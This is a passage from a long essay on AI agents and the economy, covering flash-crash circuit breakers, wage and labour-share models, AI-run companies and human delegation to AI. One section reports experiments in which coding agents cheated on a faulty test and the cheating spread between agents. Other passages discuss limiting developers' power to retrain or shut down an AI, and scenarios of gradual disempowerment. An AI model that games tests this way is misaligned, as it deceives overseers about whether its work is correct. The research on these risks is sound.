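| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The fast firms trade more than 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls by another 1.7%. |
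| 2:45:28 | The exchange's safety system pauses trading in the futures for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover. |
| Until about 3:00 | Many programs have stopped trading individual shares, so some shares change hands for a cent and others for $100,000. Most prices then return to normal. |

The fund's program treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. When the fast firms passed contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster. Hadfield and Koh put the temporary loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. They say trading algorithms probably made the crash worse, but do not claim that the algorithms caused it. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

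### Pauses and batch auctions

The five-second pause was triggered by a circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast. US exchanges had had circuit breakers for the whole stock market since the late 1980s, but share prices didn't fall quite far enough that day to trigger them. Within weeks, regulators introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares whose price moved by 10% in five minutes. But pauses can backfire. China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it the same week, after traders apparently rushed to sell before the next halt.

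Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim wanted to change how exchanges work every day, not just in a crisis. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), they argue that exchanges reward tiny advantages in speed because they process orders one at a time. Suppose ten equally fast firms see news that makes a share more valuable, and one of them still has an offer to sell at the old price. That firm tries to withdraw its offer while the other nine try to buy. The seller loses the race nine times out of ten, and it covers such losses by giving ordinary investors slightly worse prices.

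One proposal is for exchanges to collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fill them together at a single price. A firm that is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than its rivals then benefits only when news arrives in the last thousandth of the interval. Otherwise, all the firms get their orders in, and whoever offers the best price wins.

Neither the five-second pause in 2010 nor a batch auction held every tenth of a second gives people time to assess a market. The pause helped because it interrupted programs whose sales were setting off more sales, and gave buyers time to return. A batch auction makes traders compete on price instead of speed. A delay far too short for human judgement can therefore improve trading between machines, but a person who has to approve a purchase needs minutes or hours.

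The best delay before trading could be much longer for bicycles than for shares. If a marketplace held all offers for an hour, agents would have several to compare and slow sellers would have a fair chance. Most buyers would lose very little by waiting, though someone who needs a taxi would lose a lot.

Markets in which AI agents trade goods may lack other features of the stock market. A few exchanges handle most share trading and can stop it, while agents may deal with each other on thousands of websites that no one can stop all at once. One share in a company is the same as another, so an exchange can recognise an absurd price, but the right price for a ten-year-old bicycle is much less certain. Exchanges could cancel the worst trades of 2010 because no goods had been shipped, but goods sold by agents may already be on their way to the buyer. A website that slows its agents down may also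 lose customers to one that doesn't, unless the law applies the same rule to both.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

Circuit breakers react to prices, but agents can spread bad behaviour to each other without moving any price. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether cheating spreads. Each agent was asked to write a program but could report a problem instead. One of the tests was faulty, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions prohibited cheating, but it was the only way to pass. An agent could, for example, make its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

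Only 7% of agents running one OpenAI model cheated when they worked alone. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' programs, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

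Catching cheating helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that later saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. A rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test. Warnings from an honest agent worked much better when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the earlier cheat had been accepted, but 82% did when that cheat was labelled as accepted.

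Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, in which every agent could see the work of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to 12%. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task. The experiments made honesty unusually unrewarding, because no honest program could pass every test.

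A market's list of completed sales could have the same effect as the record of accepted programs. If a platform immediately marks the sale of a non-existent bicycle as successful, other sellers' agents may learn from it. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests. A marketplace could similarly wait to count a sale until the buyer has the bicycle. This would delay the sale's effect on the seller's reputation but would not delay the deal.

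### Companies run by AI agents

Clark predicts that by November 2027 autonomous companies will have revenues of tens of millions of dollars, and that companies run by people and AI together will have hundreds of millions or even billions. By comparison, the agents in Anthropic's office market traded about $4,000 worth of goods in all. But revenue is a fairly easy target, since a company that resells computing power at a 1% margin can report $20 million in revenue while making only $200,000 in gross profit. An autonomous company that stayed profitable for years without people checking its work would be more impressive.

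People could own most of these companies under existing law. Shareholders would collect the profits, and directors would formally approve the agents' decisions. Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person, but a director can follow an agent's advice on everything.

A company run for the benefit of AIs would be much stranger. Project Deal included a harmless hint of this when an employee let her agent buy something for itself and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Hadfield and Koh describe a theoretical model in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines, and buyers can't perfectly identify those that copy themselves too readily. Those machines multiply until all economic activity consists of machines making machines, and people consume nothing. The model shows that ordinary market prices might not prevent this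 outcome, but it doesn't show that real owners or governments would let it happen.

An AI that worked for its own benefit would need a way to keep what it earned. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes giving agents identities independent of any human operator, along with digital wallets, so that they can own assets and make binding agreements. A wallet lets an agent control money, but courts would still have to decide whether the agent owns that money and who pays if the agent breaks a contract.

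Hadfield and Koh consider two ways to assign liability for harm that AI agents cause. The law could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that is responsible for whatever it does. But courts are often reluctant to hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an owner whose only instruction was to make a million dollars may have foreseen little. Alternatively, the law could treat agents as legal persons, as it does companies, so that others could sue them directly. An agent would then need assets that a court could seize. If it had $50,000 and caused $2 million of damage, its victims would recover at most 2.5% of their losses unless the law also required insurance.

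Legal personhood would not be enough to make an AI an independent owner, because its developer could still change its goals by retraining it, or switch it off. For an AI to own a company independently, the law would have to limit the developer's power to do either, which would also make a dangerous AI harder to stop.

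## Wages, ownership and the work people still want from people

Very few people could live on the profits of a company run by agents. Most live on wages, and an employer has no reason to pay a person more than an agent would cost to do the same work equally well. An agent's main cost is computing, so a worker's wage can't rise above the price of the computing needed to replace them.

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $25 an hour, and the computing for an hour of the same work costs $50 today, so it doesn't yet limit the bookkeeper's wage. If the cost falls tenfold a year, it reaches $25 in less than four months, and from then on the bookkeeper has to accept less or find other work. After about ten months, the cost falls below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, and an employer can't legally pay a bookkeeper that little.

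| Time | Computing that replaces an hour of work | Most that 2,000 hours of work could earn |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $50 | $100,000 |
| After one year | $5 | $10,000 |
| After two years | $0.50 | $1,000 |
| After three years | $0.05 | $100 |

If the cost fell by a factor of only 1.8 a year, the efficiency gain that Epoch AI's November figures imply, it would take 14 months to reach $25 and more than three years to reach the minimum wage. An employer who needs a person to check the agent's work would have to add that person's pay to the agent's cost.

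Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues that people could keep well-paid work even if AI were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from legal work. The price of computing likewise depends on what else it can do. If a chip can do either an hour of bookkeeping or an hour of legal work that clients buy for $200, its owner won't sell the hour for $5 of bookkeeping while legal clients are still waiting.

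The AI researcher Jan Kulveit replies in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* that an AI, unlike the lawyer, can start another copy of itself to do the typing, at only the cost of the computing that copy uses. Comparative advantage would still hold, but wages could be a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, or less than a tenth of a cent an hour. At that wage, explaining the job to a person would cost more than the work was worth. The optimistic argument therefore depends on computing staying scarce.

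### Restrepo on labour's shrinking share

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what happens in the long run if AI can do every kind of valuable work given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without end.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless somebody does more of it or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, science and national defence. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow while the amount of it stays the same and its price stays moderate. He suggests literature, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

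In his model, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because growth would otherwise stop. People can still do this work, but they earn only the value of the computing they save. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people, because so many are available to do it that wages are too low to justify using computing instead. Pay for that work does not keep rising.

Suppose people's work is worth 100 units of output a year and computing produces another 100, so workers receive half of all income. If the supply of computing then grows a hundredfold, output rises to 10,100. Workers still earn 100, but that is now about 1% of the total.

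Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't end up with less than they earned before AI. If they did, some of them could move to a region without AI, work as people used to, and produce more than they were being paid. But the argument covers only total wages, so many individuals could lose. It also depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce resources. If the region needs farmland, its residents would have to outbid companies that want the land for data centres.

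*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gets a different result because it assumes that machines can never do some essential physical task. If buyers always spend 30% of their money on such work, workers keep 30% of all income, no matter how much computing power there is. Catalini and colleagues also reject the claim in Restrepo's title, because they expect human checking to remain scarce.

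### Korinek and Suh's race between machines and wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In its model, machines become able to do harder tasks each year. If there is a limit to how hard human work can be, machines will eventually be able to do all of it. If there are always harder tasks, and enough of them, wages can rise forever.

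| Scenario | Tasks that machines become able to do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise by roughly 2% a year, along with output |
| Baseline AGI | All of them within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | All of them within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many at once, then few | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

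Wages can collapse while people are still needed for some tasks. When machines become able to do a task, the people who did it move to the remaining tasks, where there are soon more workers than needed. Some people then have to compete directly with machines. In the fourth scenario, companies eventually build so many machines that the tasks still done by people limit production, and wages recover.

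This collapse and Restrepo's claim about total wages can both hold because they use different baselines. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage in their model falls from about 1.4 units today to 0.5, which is exactly what a person could produce without any machines. Restrepo compares future wages with those in an economy that has no computing. Workers could therefore earn as much as Restrepo predicts and still lose nearly two-thirds of their current pay, because part of that pay comes from working with machines.

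Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If a fixed resource such as minerals receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, because the shortage of minerals limits how many machines are worth building. If machines also automate research, productivity can rise so fast that wages grow without limit. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely but don't combine them in one model.

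In the baseline AGI scenario, wages keep growing if the government deliberately slows automation. The country gives up little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all of the output it could have had.

### Jones on weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, accepts that AI will keep improving quickly but expects it to change the economy slowly. A hospital with perfect, free diagnosis still needs someone to turn patients over in bed. Jones calls tasks like this weak links, because the scarcest one limits how much the whole process can produce.

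In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate how much output would rise if machines did some of the economy's work in unlimited amounts. If that work accounts for a share *s* of the economy, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. If σ is 0, output doesn't rise at all, and as σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit.

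| σ | Gain from unlimited software (2% of the economy) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (a third of the economy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, so unlimited cognitive work adds less than a fifth to output, but the result depends heavily on that value. The calculation also assumes the replaced workers stay idle, though some accountants would presumably retrain as electricians or nurses, which would strengthen the weak links.

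Weak links, the tasks that limit output because machines can't do them, are good for workers' pay. If people always have to do 5% of tasks and machines do the rest without limit, output rises only about 3.6-fold, but workers get practically all the income because their work is the only scarce thing left. If machines can do the last 5% too, their owners get all the income and growth explodes. Restrepo and Jones reason similarly but reach opposite conclusions about workers, mainly because Restrepo assumes machines can eventually do every task.

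In simulations that continue the historical pattern of automation, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. No real economy can have infinite income, so growth would run into a limit that the model leaves out.

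History suggests that economic change will be slower. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) cites Jones's observation that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. But AI agents increasingly work without the human operators those computers needed.

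The measurements behind the simulations are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks industries had automated in each period. By their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers across US business. If ChatGPT's answers put the rate of automation at twice its true level, the minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

### Jobs in late 2026

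Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, fewer than one US job in 700. It also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the industry's trend would predict, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake. The two cover different periods, and the layoff count is based on announcements, which leave out jobs that companies stopped filling, as IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) points out.

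The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI also varies a great deal from month to month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 such cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI's abilities can't have changed that much, so the figures probably reflect the timing of a few large announcements and what companies want to tell investors.

The shortfall in white-collar jobs may matter more than the layoffs. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two research groups, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap (Irwin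 and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

Beginners seem to have fared worst. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8% below its recent average, while across the whole economy it hardly changed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries and found that 11% of companies using AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12% of the others. Among employers who said AI had played some part in their cuts, 47% said inexperienced staff had been hit harder and 9% said experienced staff had, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026).

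Employment has already changed sharply in a few occupations. Goldman Sachs found US call-centre employment 39% below its trend. Its paper *The jobs AI is likely to boost and those it may disrupt* estimated earlier in 2026 that AI had reduced job growth across the economy by about 16,000 a month and raised unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. Unemployment was 4% in November.

These figures are very weak evidence about superintelligence, because they describe systems that can replace people at some tasks, while the most dramatic forecasts concern systems that can do all of them. A healthy job market doesn't rule those forecasts out either, since wages rise at first even in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the future in which workers eventually receive everything looks the same for 75 years as the one in which they receive nothing. Wages in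 jobs that agents can already do, such as answering customers' calls, would be a better early test of the computing-cost limit than total employment.

### When buyers want a person

The limit on wages assumes that a machine can supply what the buyer wants. If an audience wants to watch a person play the violin, a machine can't supply that, however much computing power it has.

Restrepo doubts that many preferences for human workers would last. He imagines an AI that matches the world's best therapists, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is always available, and asks who would still insist on a human. The argument is persuasive for medicine, where the parents of a sick child mostly want the child to get well. It is weaker for a widower who wants company, because he may partly value the fact that somebody chose to spend the afternoon with him.

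An apparent preference for people is sometimes a preference for something they happen to provide. A commenter on Kulveit's essay noted that artists still hire live models even though photographs are plentiful. Another commenter, an artist, thought this was because drawing from life trains the eye to turn a solid body into a flat picture. A robot that could hold a pose would serve that purpose equally well.

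Other buyers care about who does the work. Sports fans want to see what a human body can do. Someone who buys a handmade mug may like to picture the potter making it. A novelist may value a prize from a jury of other novelists more than a model's top score, even if the model predicts readers' opinions better, because the prize means that people she respects read her book and admired it.

Work that buyers still want done by people could pay very well in a rich economy. If buyers spend 2% of a $30 trillion economy on it and ten million people do it, each earns $60,000. If the economy grows tenfold and buyers still spend 2%, each earns $600,000. But if 90 million people who have lost other jobs join them, each earns $60,000 again. Korinek and Suh similarly find that wages can keep growing if society reserves enough work for people, in what they call "nostalgic jobs".

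Experiments confirm that people rate art more highly when it is labelled as human-made. Bellaiche and colleagues, in *Humans versus AI* (2023), showed people AI-generated paintings, each labelled at random as human-made or AI-made. In two studies with about 150 participants each, people rated the paintings labelled human-made higher for beauty, profundity and worth, and liked them more. Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) found a similar bias in six experiments with nearly 3,000 participants, including among people who said they couldn't tell the two kinds of art apart.

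People may rate AI work lower and still pay as much for it. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson of Bowdoin College gave about 650 people the first half of a story written by ChatGPT, and told half of them that the writer Jason Brown had written it. Readers who knew that AI had written the story found it more predictable and less authentic, yet they gave up as much of their pay and time to read the ending as the others did. A few dollars for the end of a story may be a poor guide to what people would pay for a painting or a wedding band, but the result is a reason not to treat lower ratings as proof that people will pay more for human work.

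### If nobody can trust the label

Suppose buyers would pay $50 for a handmade mug and $10 for an identical one from a factory, and a potter needs $30 to cover costs. If buyers can't tell which mugs are handmade and 30% of those labeled "handmade" are fake, a mug with that label is worth $38 to them on average. Once more than half are fake, it is worth less than $30, and honest potters go out of business even though buyers value handmade mugs as much as before.

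Quality alone may not protect human authors and artists from AI competition. Experts mostly preferred passages from Chakrabarty and Dhillon's specially trained models to human ones, and Scott Alexander's readers did little better than chance at telling AI pictures from human art.

Sellers could restore trust by letting buyers watch the work or by paying inspectors to visit the workshop. This is practical for furniture but harder for a novel, because an inspector can't easily tell whether the words an author types came from a machine. Customers can see who is doing live work, but even then a good enough robot could pass for a person. Korinek and Suh mention a robot priest that deliberately makes occasional mistakes so that nobody notices it is a robot.

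A preference for people may also become hard to defend. If AI judges were demonstrably fairer than human ones, a defendant might reasonably object to being tried by a human. Preferring a human violinist doesn't wrong anyone in a comparable way, so people may go on performing concerts for longer than they go on judging court cases.

### Who is paid when capital earns most of the income

If Restrepo is right, most income will eventually go to whoever owns the computing power. US employees' share of national income was falling long before AI agents existed. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) reports that it fell from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to corporate profits rose from 7.2% to 11.7%.

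Replacing lost wages could be quite cheap in a much richer economy. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) proposes giving workers a small part of the extra output. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers earn 60. If output grows to 1,000 and wages fall to 30, a transfer of 3% of output would bring workers back to 60. Their share of all income would then be only 6%, down from 60%, so they might reasonably ask for more.

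Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on the economy, would rather use the gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. This would preserve the bargaining power workers have when employers compete for them, but only if the public keeps choosing to pay for human work that machines could do more cheaply.

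All these plans need a government willing and able to carry them out. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) argues that if human expertise lost its economic value, the central problem would be keeping democracy stable without a labour market that spreads income widely. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that states and companies have less reason to look after people whose work they no longer depend on.

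Kulveit takes the objection further, noting that most economic models assume that owners keep what they own. A share in a data centre is a database entry that has value because a state is willing to enforce the owner's claim. Dictatorships and colonial powers have often taken property from people who couldn't defend it. If AIs ran the companies, the courts and the police, human shareholders would depend on those AIs to respect their claims.

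AIs might also become owners and consumers, and total output could then rise sharply without people getting any of it. Even if AIs respected people's property rights, they could influence what the owners want, much as parents shape a five-year-old's preferences.

To show how easily forecasts could go wrong, Kulveit imagines an analysis that makes ten such assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is then only 0.6%. This number is illustrative, since real assumptions aren't independent and a wrong one doesn't always change the conclusion. One commenter objected that the essay gives no clear example of a model whose conclusions fail for such reasons. The commenter thought forecasts of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share would hold even if some AIs were consumers or influenced what people want.

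Kulveit's argument is more damaging to the proposed remedies. A pension fund with shares in every AI company protects its members only as long as somebody enforces their claim. A universal income also depends on enforcement, because a government can cut it. Workers today can back such claims by threatening to strike, but that threat weakens as employers stop needing them. People may therefore find it easier to secure a share of the income before agents replace most of their work than afterwards.

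## Handing decisions over: personal autonomy and public control

Laws that give people a share of the income from AI take years to pass, and people might not have that long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the problem by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. On that timeline, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb explodes about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and astronauts walk on the Moon in 1929.

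If the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have had less than an hour to talk his submarine's captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. After the actual crisis, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and adviser, wrote that the administration would probably have chosen a very different and much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

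If everything sped up equally, Kennedy would also think ten times faster, and history would turn out the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology advances at its historical rate but everyone is awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. People have to follow the news, argue about it, run for office and learn new skills in that time, which puts everyone in the position of Kokotajlo's slow observer.

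If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does today, a US president's four-year term would bring forty years' worth of new technology. A parliament that took three years to write a law on a new weapon would finish it after thirty years' worth of further development. Governments would also learn less from their mistakes, because they would have to choose each policy before seeing the results of the last.

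Faster research wouldn't necessarily change how long any one crisis lasts. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers had days to argue partly because Soviet ships needed days to reach Cuba, and faster research wouldn't by itself make ships sail faster. New weapons can shorten a crisis, as ballistic missiles did when they cut the warning of a nuclear attack from hours to about half an hour. But other inventions, such as better ways to detect a false alarm, can give leaders more time.

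### What AI advisers could do in 20 minutes

An AI adviser could have studied thousands of possible Soviet moves before the ultimatum arrived, and checked every reported fact while Kennedy was reading the first page. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to forecast events better than the best human forecasters. They also suggest that AI diplomats could help rivals reach agreements. Two governments could each share their secrets with an AI negotiator, and the negotiators could then delete everything except the deal.

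AI advisers could replace days of staff work, but a leader would still have to understand the advice and decide whether to trust it. Officials often choose human advisers for their loyalty or ideology, and might listen to an AI only when they liked its answer. Some steps would also remain slow. An AI can draft a treaty between two countries in a minute, but their legislatures would take just as long to ratify it.

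Some problems could arise before AI advisers are good enough to help. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. A later, wiser AI could do little to restore democracy if the same group controlled it.

A leader with 20 minutes and an excellent adviser will also be tempted to let the adviser decide.

### How delegation grows

Delegation means giving an agent the power to decide or act on one's behalf. Suppose Marta owns a small hotel and has an AI agent suggest each day's room prices. She spends ten minutes a day checking them. One day in ten, she catches a mistake that would have cost her $60, so checking saves her an average of $6 a day, or $36 per hour of checking. A year later, the agent makes such a mistake only one day in a hundred. Checking now saves her only $3.60 an hour, so she sensibly stops and lets the agent set the prices.

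After two more years, Marta no longer knows what a room is worth on a wet weekend in March. She has lost her skill much as reviewers at work can lose theirs. The hotels nearby have agents that change their prices every few minutes. Marta can switch her own agent off whenever she likes, but she would then set prices only once a day, do it badly, and lose more bookings than she can afford to.

Every step was reasonable, and Marta never decided to give up control of her business. If the agent began to favour the booking website that supplies it, she would probably not notice.

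Ezra Klein describes the same process on a larger scale in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, the Bulgarian version of a New York Times column. Companies hand over work and then management decisions to gain an advantage over their competitors, and governments hand over battlefield decisions to make their armed forces faster and deadlier. Companies and governments that refuse fall behind.

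Early steps toward handing decisions to AI are already popular. Klein reports that Muse, an assistant from Meta, had led Apple's app rankings for weeks. He considers it a fairly simple model that is useful because people give it access to their email, calendars and bank accounts. According to Fakti, a Bulgarian news site that summarised the column, Muse can answer messages and make reservations, and it becomes more convenient as people share more of their lives with it.

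### When a person can still take a decision back

In her first year, Marta could see why the agent suggested a price, judge how well that price had worked, and take over at little cost. By her third year, she was deferring to the agent and could no longer assess it. She could still legally switch it off, but she no longer knew when to, and doing so had become expensive.

Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who use satellite navigation and can no longer find their way by the stars. They still control where they go, because they can see whether they have arrived. Patients can't judge a surgeon's decisions very well, but other surgeons can, and a regulator can take away a bad surgeon's licence. Deference becomes much more dangerous when neither the person nor anyone independent can tell good advice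 from bad.

Experts in some fields may be getting close to that point. Klein describes a test in which theoretical physicists gave AI systems 50 unpublished problems, each about a day's work for a specialist. The best system solved 98% of them for less than $3 each. The physicists had at first given it a lower score, but the mistakes were their own, as the model's responses had stated. They could still confirm this because the problems were short enough to rework. If a problem had needed twenty years, they might have had to accept the model's answer without checking it.

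### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that people were already giving up their own judgement. Their study, led by researchers at Anthropic, covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's Claude models between 12 and 19 December 2025. By their definition, people are "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

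When someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an AI could convince her that the forest is worthless scrub. It could also pressure her into caring less about nature than she really does. Or, if she has no time to write to the planning authority, it could draft a letter that misrepresents her view.

Researchers can rarely tell from one conversation what a person truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They separately counted conversations with signs that it had happened, such as a user's regret.

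| What the AI could distort | Example of a severe case | Severe potential, per million conversations | Signs that it had happened, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 760 | 480 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI on moral questions | Between 100 and 760 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 100 and 760 | 180 |

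The last column also includes cases with only moderate potential. Severe cases were rare, but at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with about 5% of those about health and less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. People seem to hand over their judgement most often on personal questions, where no test can show them that the answer is wrong.

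Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, along with instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Some who sent such messages regretted it and told Claude "it wasn't me". But most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended. The study could easily miss people who never realised anything had gone wrong, or who realised later and didn't tell Claude.

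The study may also have counted some harmless conversations. Another copy of Claude rated each conversation on a four-point scale from none to severe, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one point of a human's. This is a lenient test, since random guesses would be that close between half and three-quarters of the time. The study cannot show that Claude made anyone worse off, because nobody knows what the same people would have done with advice from a friend or an internet forum.

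### People like being told they are right

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they had apparently come to believe something false. Their ratings were below average only when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that they had acted or judged against their own values. Training models to maximize immediate approval could therefore make the problem worse.

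Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's own preference models would push Claude towards taking over people's judgement. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer, generated 32 answers to each and let the preference model choose. Its choices were about as disempowering as the answers in general, so it pushed Claude neither towards such answers nor away from them.

Signs of disempowerment became more common in user-rated conversations with Claude between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The increase also appeared within individual topics, so a shift towards personal questions doesn't fully explain it. People may have come to trust Claude more, or to tell it more about their troubles. Or Claude may have made fewer simple mistakes, so that fewer people sent ratings to complain about them and disempowering conversations became a larger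 share of those rated.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, tested how radiologists respond to bad advice. In the experiment, 27 radiologists graded breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

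People's willingness to follow an AI can also do them good. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Whether deference helps or harms people depends heavily on the quality of the advice, so it is very important that somebody can still judge that advice.

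### Institutions that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit doubts that human owners could rely on their property rights in an economy run by AIs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he wrote with several colleagues, makes the broader argument that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A culture that discouraged people from farming or raising children would not have lasted long.

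A government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages will soon run short of money if its schools fail or an epidemic keeps people at home. If it gets 80% from data centres instead, it loses more from a power cut than from an epidemic. Voters can still remove it, but between elections it has less reason to care whether they are healthy or educated.

The changes could reinforce each other. Companies that depend on AI could use their profits to lobby for laws that suit AI. AI-made films and news could make those laws seem normal, and the laws could then direct more money to the companies. No AI would have to plan any of this. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

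Oil-rich countries offer an imperfect comparison, since their governments can also get much of their income from something other than their citizens' work. Some of these governments treat their citizens badly. Norway's doesn't, but the country was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969. Good institutions can evidently survive when a state needs its people's work less, though Norway still needed most of its people to do other jobs.

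*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* goes further and predicts that people will voluntarily give AIs more and more power in a vicious cycle, even if every AI does what its user and developer want, and that humanity is unlikely to survive the result for long. This is well beyond what the evidence about chatbots supports, since it so far shows people delegating personal tasks such as writing love letters, rather than the work of government.

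### Would everyone lose control, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, objects that somebody would still own the AIs and run the governments. People could lose their wages while a few owners became enormously rich. AIs might make nearly all films and songs, but people would still choose which to pay for. The notes estimate that all of humanity losing power despite well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues what people want, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

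The notes contain a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power. If a few dozen presidents and company bosses each had a truthful superintelligent adviser, it is unclear why they would compete so fiercely that they all lost control. There would be few enough of them to negotiate, and their advisers could warn them in time. But even according to the notes, this offers little reassurance to everyone else.

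They also argue that handing decisions to an aligned AI could be very good. Politicians can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If AIs were wiser and cared more about the public, insisting that humans decide might be like letting a ten-year-old decide. People could have more influence over what happens to them under such a system than under present governments, even if they made fewer decisions.

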